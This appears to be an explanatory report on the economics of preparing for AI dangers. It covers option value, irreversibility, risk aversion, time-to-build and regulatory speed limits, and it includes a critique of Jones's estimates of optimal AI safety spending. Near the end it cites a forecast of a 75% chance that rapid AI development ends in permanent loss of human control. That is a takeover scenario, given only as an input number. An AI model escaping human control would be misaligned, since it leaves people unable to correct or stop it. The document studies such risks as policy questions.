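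With six named forms, covering all of them gains 5 more than the general measure does, assuming the list is complete. If there is a 4% chance that the danger, should it appear, will take an unlisted form, the six specific measures save 4% less, a reduction of 5, and the two strategies are equally good. With three named forms, that chance would have to be 40% for the strategies to be equal.

A 4% chance is small compared with the 18% to 24% chance of novelty in the earlier species-counting example. So a developer with a fairly long list should probably choose the general measure, even if covering the whole list looks slightly better.

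General measures can also fail against new forms of danger. Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, criticise earlier models for assuming that one general measure protects every target, when an emergency service, for example, may cover only one region. Similarly, a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing an AI model would do little against a dangerous capability if users had already copied the model onto their own computers.

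The chance at which the two strategies are equally good rises from 4% to about 6% if the general measure works on only half of the unnamed forms, and to about 11% if it works on none. Once the chance of an unnamed form exceeds 37.5%, a general measure that works only on named forms isn't worth its cost of 50 either. A developer could test a general measure by having outsiders invent dangers its designers hadn't considered and counting how many it handles.

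### Warnings and preparations that expire

Reacting is much cheaper if the developer gets a warning. If it learns seven months ahead that the capability is coming and what form it will take, it can start on a defence at once. The harm then lasts only five months, and the expected loss falls from 125 to 0.5 × (10 + 5 × 20) = 55. With general preparation, the defence would be ready in time and the expected loss would be 5. General preparation is therefore worth 50, exactly what it costs.

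Shorter warnings may make no difference to the choice. A four-month warning shortens the harm by four months with or without general preparation, so general preparation is still worth 80. Beyond four months, its value falls by 10 for each extra month of warning and reaches zero at twelve months.

The warning has to be reliable. If the developer gets seven months' notice in only 80% of cases and none in the rest, the general measure gains 6 after costs. The developer also loses 10 each time a false alarm leads it to build a defence it doesn't need. A warning that doesn't reveal the danger's form may not help much, because the developer can't start building a defence until it knows what to defend against.

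Test scores may not warn developers early enough for them to prepare. In the earlier cybersecurity example, revising the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 brought the expected date of a dangerous ability forward by about 13 months. A developer that had planned around the first estimate could have lost all 12 months of its preparation time.

Measures prepared early, by contrast, may stop working before anyone needs them. If the general measure starts out worth 80, loses 15% of its value each year, and the danger appears after three years, the measure will by then be worth 80 × 0.85³, or about 49, slightly less than its cost.

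Specific measures may stop working sooner than general ones, since a filter built for one type of model may not work on the next. Suppose that by the time the danger appears, each specific measure has a 70% chance of still working and the general measure has a 90% chance. The general measure then gains 22. Covering every form with specific measures gains 27.5 if there are four forms but only 12.5 if there are five, so it is now best only up to four forms instead of six. Regular practice could keep a general measure useful for longer, but the developer should include the cost of practice in the measure's price.

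### Who bears the harm

Society should pay up to 80 for the general measure, which has a 50% chance of preventing eight months of harm at 20 a month. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm loses 2 a month, so it would pay at most 8. It would have to bear at least 62.5% of the harm to be willing to spend 50.

Uncertainty about the form a danger will take makes this problem worse. If there is only one possible form, the developer's own expected loss from reacting is 0.5 × (10 + 12 × 2) = 17, so it will pay 15 for specific preparation. If there are two possible forms, each specific measure is worth only 8.5 to the developer, so it will buy neither. A developer that prepares well for a familiar danger may therefore do nothing about a group of less familiar ones that are just as harmful in total.

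Developers could share the cost. If ten developers each bear a tenth of the harm and a joint response team would protect them all, each could pay 5 for a benefit worth 8. But each would do better if the other nine paid and it didn't. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) studied a similar problem among insured people whose risks can spread to one another. They found that people who can't coordinate spend too little on protection, and that deductibles, or insurance that makes the party at fault pay, can partly correct this.

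Making developers liable for all the harm would help only if they could pay for it. A fully liable developer with assets of 60 would lose everything whether the total loss was 250 or 90, so it would pay nothing for the general measure. Regulators could require the preparation directly or make developers carry enough insurance, but an insurer would need a way to price dangers that nobody has identified.

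### Lowering the chance or lowering the size

In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich give door locks as an example of self-protection and sprinkler systems as an example of self-insurance. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

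The general measure in the example is self-insurance because it reduces the harm from a danger without making the danger less likely. Removing instructions for making weapons from a model's training data is self-protection because it lowers the chance of a danger. Self-protection often requires knowing the danger's form. A developer could prevent every danger on the list without that knowledge by canceling the training run, but would also lose all the benefits.

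If the decision maker is neutral about risk, halving the chance of a loss is worth as much as halving its size. In the example, each would be worth 62.5. The two values differ if the loss would be a large share of everything society has.

Suppose society's wealth is 500 and its welfare is −1/wealth, so each further unit of loss reduces welfare more than the last. Removing the danger entirely is then worth about 167 instead of 125, and the general measure about 116 instead of 80. Halving the size of the loss is worth about 93, while halving its chance is worth about 58, which is less than a risk-neutral society would pay.

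The reason is that society pays for self-protection even when the disaster happens anyway, and it then has less left to live on. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that greater risk aversion always increases spending on self-insurance but does not always increase spending on self-protection. The effect on self-protection depends on how likely the loss is. If the danger in the example had a 5% chance of appearing instead of 50%, halving the chance would be worth about 11, compared with 6.25 for a risk-neutral society. So caution is a good reason to pay extra to make an unlikely disaster less likely, but a poor one when the disaster will probably happen anyway.

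Courbage and colleagues explain that a very cautious person may spend less on self-insurance that might not work, because the worst result is to pay for it and still suffer the full loss. If the general measure in the example fails, society is left with 200 instead of 250. Nobody can be sure that a measure works until the loss occurs, especially if it is designed for dangers that don't exist yet.

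Buying insurance from a company can also affect how much people spend on protection. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance replaces self-insurance but can encourage self-protection, for instance if the insurer charges less to customers who are less likely to claim. Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, find an exception to the replacement effect when losses vary in size: people may buy more of both insurance and self-insurance if insurance is expensive and self-insurance does little about the largest losses. A developer whose procedures handle ordinary incidents well but not the worst ones might be in this position.

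### Several catastrophes at once

Standard cost-benefit analysis treats each project separately, which works if the projects are small compared with the economy. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows how this approach can fail when the projects are large. The paper measures willingness to pay as a share of society's present and future consumption.

In their example, two catastrophes are certain to occur, and each would halve future consumption. With the same kind of welfare function as above, society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one of them. If the other catastrophe didn't exist, it would give up only 33%, because it would be richer in future and need the help less. To avert both, it would give up 60% rather than 80%, because each further cut in consumption hurts more.

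Now suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project looks worthwhile by itself, but society should pay for only one, because after averting the first catastrophe, averting the second is worth only 33% of remaining consumption. It can also be a mistake to avert the most serious catastrophe before considering the others. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with three catastrophes, the best plan is to avert the two less serious ones and accept the risk of the worst.

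AI safety budgets are far below 35% of consumption, so spending alone is unlikely to create this conflict soon. The conflict could arise if protection meant giving up much of the benefit of AI, for example by not developing larger models for many years. A government that valued that sacrifice separately for each possible danger would overestimate how much society should give up to avoid them all.

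### When the worst cases dominate

So far, the example has treated the size of the harm as known. But some kinds of loss have a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) puts the chance of a result more than three standard deviations above the mean at 0.13% under a bell curve and 1.5% under a typical fat-tailed distribution. With such losses, past records are also a poor guide to the next extreme. A new sprint record is usually close to the old one, but the next American hurricane to set a cost record may be far costlier than any before it.

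Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails arise naturally when people must learn from limited data. Suppose possible changes in consumption follow a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. A finite number of observations can't rule out a very wide curve. Averaging over all the widths that remain possible gives a distribution that looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has much fatter tails.

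Weitzman assumed that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In his model, as disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. He concluded that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one certain unit of future consumption, unless something limits how bad a disaster can be. He called this result the dismal theorem.

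A simpler calculation shows why the limit matters. Suppose disasters could leave society with a tenth of its consumption, a hundredth, and so on. In one version, their chances are 10%, 1% and so on, each 10 times rarer than the last. In another, the chances are 1%, 0.01% and so on, each 100 times rarer. Welfare is again −1/consumption, and no disaster can push consumption below some floor. The table gives the share of consumption that society would pay to remove the whole risk.

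| Lowest possible consumption | Worth paying if tenfold worse disasters are 10 times rarer | Worth paying if they are 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's | 50% | 8% |
| 1% of today's | 67% | 9% |
| 0.1% of today's | 75% | 9% |

If the chances fall quickly as disasters get worse, analysts can nearly ignore the most extreme ones. If they fall slowly, the answer depends heavily on the floor, which nobody can measure. Weitzman tied the floor to the value people place on avoiding death. The floor is about 1% if avoiding death is worth a hundred times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth a thousand times. The value of civilisation as a whole is presumably much higher and even harder to estimate.

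Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit. If that value has a limit, it no longer follows that society should sacrifice almost all its income, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

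The critics are right that the theorem gives no good reason to spend almost everything on one danger, especially as the same argument would apply equally to other dangers. But Weitzman's practical warning holds, because the middle and bottom rows of the table are finite and still differ a lot from the top one. Conte and Kelly found that the data are insufficient to determine whether the distribution of climate damage has a fat tail. There is even less data for AI, since nobody has yet observed a comparable catastrophe.

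The size of rare dangers also affects the choice between specific and general preparation. In the earlier case of a risk-neutral decision maker with six named forms, the two strategies were equal when the chance of an unnamed form was 4%. If an unnamed danger would do ten times as much harm each month, they are equal at about 0.6%, or at about 1.1% if the general measure works on only half of the unnamed forms.

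However, this assumes that the harm builds up steadily while the developer works on a response. If half of the 240 of harm occurred at once and the rest over the next 12 months, the general measure would be worth only 40, so the developer shouldn't pay 50 for it. If a catastrophe did all its harm in the first day, cutting the response from 12 months to 4 would save nothing. General preparation for such a danger would have to prevent the harm, for example by limiting what any new model can do until the developer has tested it.

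## When expected learning favours acting sooner

The advice to wait and learn can support caution or oppose it, depending on what the decision maker puts off. A developer that limits a new model until after testing gives up some benefit now in exchange for information. If it instead puts off protective spending until a danger is clearer, it is also waiting for information, but it leaves people exposed in the meantime.

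Protecting early may waste money, but waiting may allow irreversible harm, such as a death or the theft of a model's weights (its parameters, which let a thief run a copy).

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both concluded that even a risk-neutral planner will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace uncertain future benefits with their averages.

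Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights this year or next. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. Publishing now brings benefits of 4 this year. From next year on, a published model brings benefits of 30 if it is safe, which has a 70% chance, and does 50 of harm if it isn't. On average these later effects are worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6, so publishing now is worth 10 and publishing next year is worth 6. But if tests during the year will show whether the model is safe, the developer can wait and publish only a safe one, which is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21 on average.

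Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of the reversible choice quasi-option value, meaning the gain from new information to someone who has kept the choice open. Here it is 21 − 6 = 15, which an analyst who works with averages should add to the value of waiting. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes this from the value of information in the whole decision. Without the tests, the developer would have published at once and expected 10, so the tests are worth only 21 − 10 = 11.

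The OECD notes that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the tests would reveal nothing, the developer in the example should publish now.

The result is quite secure when the choice is all or nothing. Epstein (1980) gives a short proof in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Better information can't change the value of an irreversible choice, because nobody can act on it afterwards, but it can raise and never lower the value of the flexible choice. So if holding back was best with poor information, it is still best with good information. This holds whatever the decision maker's attitude to risk, but it assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone acts, and that holding back leaves every option open.

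### When the choice is how much

Decisions about protection are often about how much to do, and better information can then favour doing either more or less. Under Epstein's condition, the effect depends on how much one more unit of today's action will be worth later. Expected learning favours more of the action today if that unit is worth more on average when a report will arrive before the next decision than when none will, and less of it if the unit is worth less. The condition has to hold for every possible report, and if it holds for only some, the effect is ambiguous.

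In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for roads. Suppose an acre left as farmland will next year be worth either 4 more or 6 less than a paved one, with equal odds. Without news of which it will be, the planner would pave the acre next year anyway, so sparing it now adds nothing to next year's value. With news, the planner keeps the acre half the time, and sparing it adds 0.5 × 4 = 2. The planner who expects news should therefore pave less today. If the acre were instead worth either 4 or 2 more than a paved one, the planner would keep it whatever the news, and the prospect of news wouldn't affect today's decision.

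The same mathematics can also support buying less protection early. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one, and can't cancel an order. The better the information it expects, the fewer machines it orders early. If the machines are protective equipment, expected learning is a reason to delay some of the spending.

Climate policy raises both problems. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and a country that has replaced its power stations can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Charles Kolstad's 1996 model includes the second problem by assuming that a society can't reverse its spending on pollution control. According to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), this assumption made extra precaution a mistake in Kolstad's model.

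A small example shows how sunk protective costs favour delay. Protecting people costs 10, whether the developer does it this year or next, and there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is, a year without protection does permanent harm of H, and leaving people unprotected after that would do far more. If the developer will learn nothing new by next year, it should protect people now, because waiting only adds harm. If it will learn next year whether the danger is real, the average loss from waiting is 0.5 × (10 + H), which is less than 10 if H is below 10. But if the developer could recover 8 of the 10 on learning that the danger isn't real, protecting people now would cost only 6 on average, and waiting would be better only if H were below 2.

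The irreversibility of emissions also matters less than it seems to. Gollier and colleagues point out that it restricts a society only if bad news would make it want net emissions below zero, which they thought unlikely. Otherwise the society can respond by cutting later emissions. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming fails both of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so those conditions can't settle whether expected learning calls for larger cuts now. In some versions of their model, it calls for higher emissions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that expected learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

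### How much prudence it takes

Gollier and colleagues worked out which preferences would justify more precaution when scientists expect to learn more. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic good in two periods, in amounts c₁ and c₂. A fraction δ of the early amount remains toxic, and the damage, which comes only in the second period, is

x × (δ × c₁ + c₂)

where x is unknown at first. Research between the periods provides information about x at no cost.

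Better research has two opposite effects on current consumption, c₁. People will handle the risk better later, so they can consume more now. But their later consumption will also vary more, being high after good news and low after bad news, which is a reason to consume less now. The second effect is stronger only if people's prudence (how much they set aside when the future becomes riskier) is more than twice their risk aversion (how strongly they dislike risk).

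For a common family of preferences, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1, which means that doubling a person's consumption must cut the value of an extra dollar to them by less than half. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. The welfare function −1/wealth in the earlier examples has a γ of 2, so it fails the condition.

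In a numerical example, Gollier and colleagues compared useless research with research that would shift the odds between high and low damage from 50–50 to 70–30 in either direction. With γ at 0.5, the useful research lowered early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people couldn't remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With γ at 1, it made no difference unless this limit on removal was likely to bind. With γ at 2 and no such limit, it raised early consumption.

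The condition gives a definite answer only for a particular class of preferences, or for risks that are small or have only two possible levels. Gollier and Treich later concluded in *Option Value and Precaution* that these competing effects give the irreversibility argument for precaution "a weak economic basis". The condition is an even weaker guide to AI, because the economic model behind it describes damage that builds up with use. Publishing an AI model's weights is closer to the all-or-nothing case, where the argument for holding back is much stronger.

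### Projects that take years to finish

In the cases so far, a decision maker who waited could respond to news at once. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that when construction takes a long time, greater uncertainty can be a reason to start sooner. Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, explain why. If prices rise, only a firm that has already started building can benefit straight away. If prices fall, that firm can limit its loss by abandoning or selling the project. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the good outcome better without making the bad one much worse.

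A hypothetical mine costs 100 and takes a year to build. The price of copper is equally likely to rise or fall. In a calm market, the mine will be worth 160 if the price rises and 50 if it falls. In a volatile market, it will be worth 200 or 10, which has the same average. A firm that waits to see the price before building opens a year late and loses 30% of the mine's value. A firm can sell an unwanted mine for 50.

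In the calm market, starting now is worth 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 50 − 100 = 5, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (112 − 100) = 6. In the volatile market, starting now is worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 − 100 = 25, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (140 − 100) = 20. So the added uncertainty favours starting now. This result depends on both the delay in building and the option to sell the mine. In the volatile market, starting now would be worth only 5 if the firm couldn't sell the mine, and waiting would be worth 50 if it could build instantly.

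Bar-Ilan and Strange's figures exaggerated the effect. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that a technical error had affected all their numerical results, and recalculated them. The table gives the price at which a firm should start building if the project costs 1 to build and 1 a year to run.

| Yearly volatility of the price | Starting price with no delay | Starting price with a six-year delay |
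|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 20% | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 32% | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| 71% | 2.22 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 2.75 | 1.08 |

A long delay removes most of the reason to wait, but it doesn't make a firm start at a lower price than it would under certainty, at least with these numbers. Sødal found that at a volatility of about 13%, the delay would have to exceed 12 years to do that.

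In other models too, a long build time can weaken or reverse the tendency of uncertainty to delay investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) examined a firm like an electric utility. When new capacity took one year to build, uncertainty delayed investment. When it took eight years, uncertainty had much less effect and could even bring investment slightly forward, though the firm then built smaller plants. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) found that uncertainty always discourages investment if the build time is short enough, and that a longer build time widens the range in which uncertainty encourages it.

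The evidence from real projects is thinner. Marmer and Slade studied American copper mines that opened between 1835 and 1986, and concluded that greater price uncertainty had encouraged investment. At average costs, about 58% of their observations fell in the range where more uncertainty lowers the price at which an owner starts building. But their estimates also implied that owners could recover 97% of a mine's cost by giving it up, which they consider unrealistically high. The more owners can recover, the more likely uncertainty is to encourage investment. Most studies of firms' overall investment have found that uncertainty discourages it.

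### Protection that can't wait for the danger

These economists studied mines and power stations, so applying the same mechanism to protective work is an inference. Delaying a mine risks missing a period of high prices, just as delaying protective work risks missing the period when people need protection most.

Suppose a protective programme costs 100 and addresses a danger that is equally likely to be severe or mild. If the programme is ready in time, it prevents 200 of harm from a severe danger and 10 from a mild one. If the developer starts only after learning that the danger is severe, the programme prevents 140. If the danger turns out to be mild, a developer who has already started can instead move the programme's staff and equipment to another use worth 50. These are the same figures as for the mine in the volatile market, so starting now is worth 25 and waiting is worth 20. If the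 staff and equipment could not be reused, starting now would be worth only 5 and the developer should wait.

A longer lead time can make starting now the better choice, even if the programme has no other use. If a late start would prevent only 80 of harm, it would cost more than it saved, so waiting would be worth nothing.

Unlike the mine's owner, who knows that the product will be copper, the developer may build the wrong defence, and this weakens the case for starting early. If the programme doesn't suit the danger, the developer is assumed to put it to its other use and build a new one if that is still worthwhile. When a late start would prevent 140 of harm, starting early is better only if the programme has at least a 91% chance of suiting the danger. When a late start would be useless, a 67% chance is enough. Long lead times therefore justify starting with less confidence about the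 danger's form, but not building a defence that will probably be wrong.

A developer may also learn less by waiting than a mine owner, who can check the price of copper every day. This strengthens the case for starting early.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a broader form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

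Collingridge thought that better forecasting wouldn't solve this, and advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could correct cheaply after discovering a mistake. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's preference for the reversible choice, except that a society may also have to work to keep a choice reversible. For example, a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but withdrawal becomes expensive once hospitals and banks have built their systems around the model. Requiring these institutions to keep a working substitute would preserve some of the developer's ability to withdraw the model, without anyone having to know what will go wrong, but the substitute would cost money every year and wouldn't be needed in most years.

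The dilemma is a tendency that varies in strength. If knowledge comes quickly and dependence grows slowly, there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so cheaply. Testing before release is meant to create such a period.

### Four questions about when to start

A decision maker who is unsure whether to start protective work now or wait can ask:

1. Which error is harder to reverse? If the developer could resell or reuse unneeded protection but couldn't repair the harm, that favours starting. If the money is gone for good and the harm in the meantime would be small, that favours waiting.
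2. Will waiting itself produce knowledge? In the example of the published weights, waiting is better only if there is more than a 27% chance that the tests will give an answer within the year. A year in which nobody runs tests teaches very little.
3. How long will the protection take? The developer should compare this with the warning it can expect, including the time it needs to recognise the warning and agree to act.
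4. Will early work still fit the danger, and the model, when they arrive?

It makes sense for a developer to start early on a data centre secure enough to prevent the theft of model weights, because stolen weights can't be retrieved, the building takes years, and theft will still be a danger whatever the next model can do. It makes more sense to wait before building a filter for one kind of misuse of a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests on the finished model will show whether it needs the filter, and engineers may be able to build one in weeks. But waiting is safe only if the developer is willing to hold the model back until the filter works.

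## What economic models say about the size and timing of AI safety spending

In the past few years, economists have begun to calculate how much society should spend on protection from AI and how fast AI should advance while people learn about its dangers.

### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones's main calculation places no value on future generations. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more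 spending on preventing catastrophes.

How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and every year's worth of GDP spent halves whatever remains of the removable part:

risk left = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^n

where n is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending should rise until another dollar would save less than a dollar's worth of expected life. Jones's answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That makes n 1.58 and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

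| Assumption changed | Lower value | Best share of GDP | Higher value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of preventing a death | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
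| Years until the danger | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

Optimal spending falls if money is less effective than in the main case, because it reduces the risk too little, and also if money is more effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimal share to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The average optimal share was 8.1%, and 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1%. In 33% of the runs the optimal amount was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

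However, the spending shares in the March 2025 version are too high by Jones's own valuation. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. The recommended programme removes two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40% of a year's GDP, but costs 158% of a year's GDP. This appears to be because the equation counts the benefits of ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption people give up.

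With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar spent in the main case yields about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. At a 1% risk, caring about one future generation would justify spending about 4.9% of GDP.

Such risks are well within the range of expert opinion. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Very large spending can therefore still be justified, but only for people who think the risk is at least a few percent or who care about future generations. Jones's claim that a selfish person should spend heavily to reduce a 1% risk doesn't hold under the paper's main assumptions.

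### What developers spend now

Actual safety spending is hard to measure, partly because safety research and capability research overlap. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that safety took about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026.

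This gives a rough estimate in dollars. At least 73% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research and the week was typical, safety work used about $390 million of computing in six months, or $780 million a year. The estimate is probably too high for computing, because the 73% includes serving free users and the company's internal use of its models. It also leaves out salaries and the work of governments, universities and charities.

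One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, so ten developers that each spent as much as this estimate would together spend less than 3% of that. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, claims that spending is more than a thousand times too low ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). If the target is 1% of GDP, total spending would be below $290 million, and Anthropic's computing alone may now exceed this. The gap is still very large if Jones's target is right, but in the corrected calculation the target depends heavily on the assumed risk.

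Pledges and proposals for safety spending use still other measures. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over four years. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of its 2023 capacity equals 2.5% of its 2026 capacity. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use, an amount that would grow with the budgets.

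### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Jones's model does not include learning, because the risk is the same until it arrives. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that every industry can use and that improves faster than the old one, but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries won't be able to switch back. Society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

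In an example from one model of adopting a risky new technology, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Industries where a disaster would do the least harm should adopt the technology first, and others should follow as the danger looks less likely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

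In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage from misuse would be large compared with what the technology produces. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement raises the possible loss. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total. Private firms adopt too fast in the model because they bear only part of the damage.

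In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes one assumption, so that people find out about harms only by using AI and are more likely to find out the more they use it.

Suppose using AI everywhere brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it also causes damage of 30 in each. The expected net benefit is therefore −0.5 per period, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would never adopt AI. If time alone will reveal whether AI is safe before the second period, the planner should wait and adopt it only if it is safe, for an expected benefit of 0.65 × 10 = 6.5.

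If the planner can learn whether AI is safe only by using it, waiting is worth nothing. Adopting AI everywhere loses 0.5 in the first period but shows whether it is safe. If the planner can withdraw AI, adopting it everywhere is therefore worth −0.5 + 6.5 = 6. If adoption is permanent, adopting everywhere is worth −1, and the best plan is to start with about 46% of uses, which is worth about 1.

Learning by use can favour slower adoption. If the chance of damage is 30% instead of 35%, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, while one who can learn from permanent adoption should start with about 58% of uses.

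Neither laboratory testing nor learning by use suits every harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but not how ten years of AI tutoring affects schoolchildren. Use is probably better at revealing abilities nobody thought to test, as with GPT-3's chain-of-thought reasoning. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by use would be very poorly suited to a harm that could kill millions of people the first time it happened.

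### A speed limit for a company that knows more

A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies, and an AI company may learn things that the regulator can't see. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning at once and look for the rule that does best in the worst case. The company in their model cares less about harms than society does, or gains more from success.

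The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it made the decision itself, using only the information it has, and sets that as the company's maximum rate. It revises the limit as evidence arrives.

In the worst case, the company has no extra information and goes as fast as the limit allows, which gives society the same result as the regulator's own plan. If the company goes slower, it must expect to gain by limiting use of the technology until it learns more. Since the company is less cautious than society, anything that persuades it to slow down is good for society too. In the example of permanent adoption, the regulator would cap use at 46% in the first period, but a company whose private tests went badly might stop at 10%.

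Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that both has the best worst-case guarantee and would never later be one the regulator wanted to replace. The second property matters because a company that expected the rule to change might alter its behaviour to influence the next one. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit. It doesn't cover a company that would slow down for reasons that harm society, such as keeping prices high.

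### Stock, hazard and productivity

In these models, people learn about the danger as time passes or as they use the technology. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead asks how a regulator should pace a leading developer when research can reduce the danger but nobody knows by how much. Gan uses three quantities. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. The stock, S, is the safety knowledge the developer has built up. Productivity is how much a month of safety research adds to the stock.

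hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × speed) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. Slowing down lengthens each step without making it safer, and prolongs the danger from running each model. Slowing down therefore helps mainly by giving safety research more time.

The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They cover the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. If development proceeds at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. Strict risk limits would reduce that chance to about 40%. The leading country could delay for about a year before a rival caught up.

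Gan treats the strict limits as a 12-month pause at the start. The productivity of safety research is fitted so that this pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. At that productivity, a month of safety research using the usual 5% of the developer's computing removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator might want to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three leading companies combined. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would create a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, so if productivity is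 below about 57% of the fitted value, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

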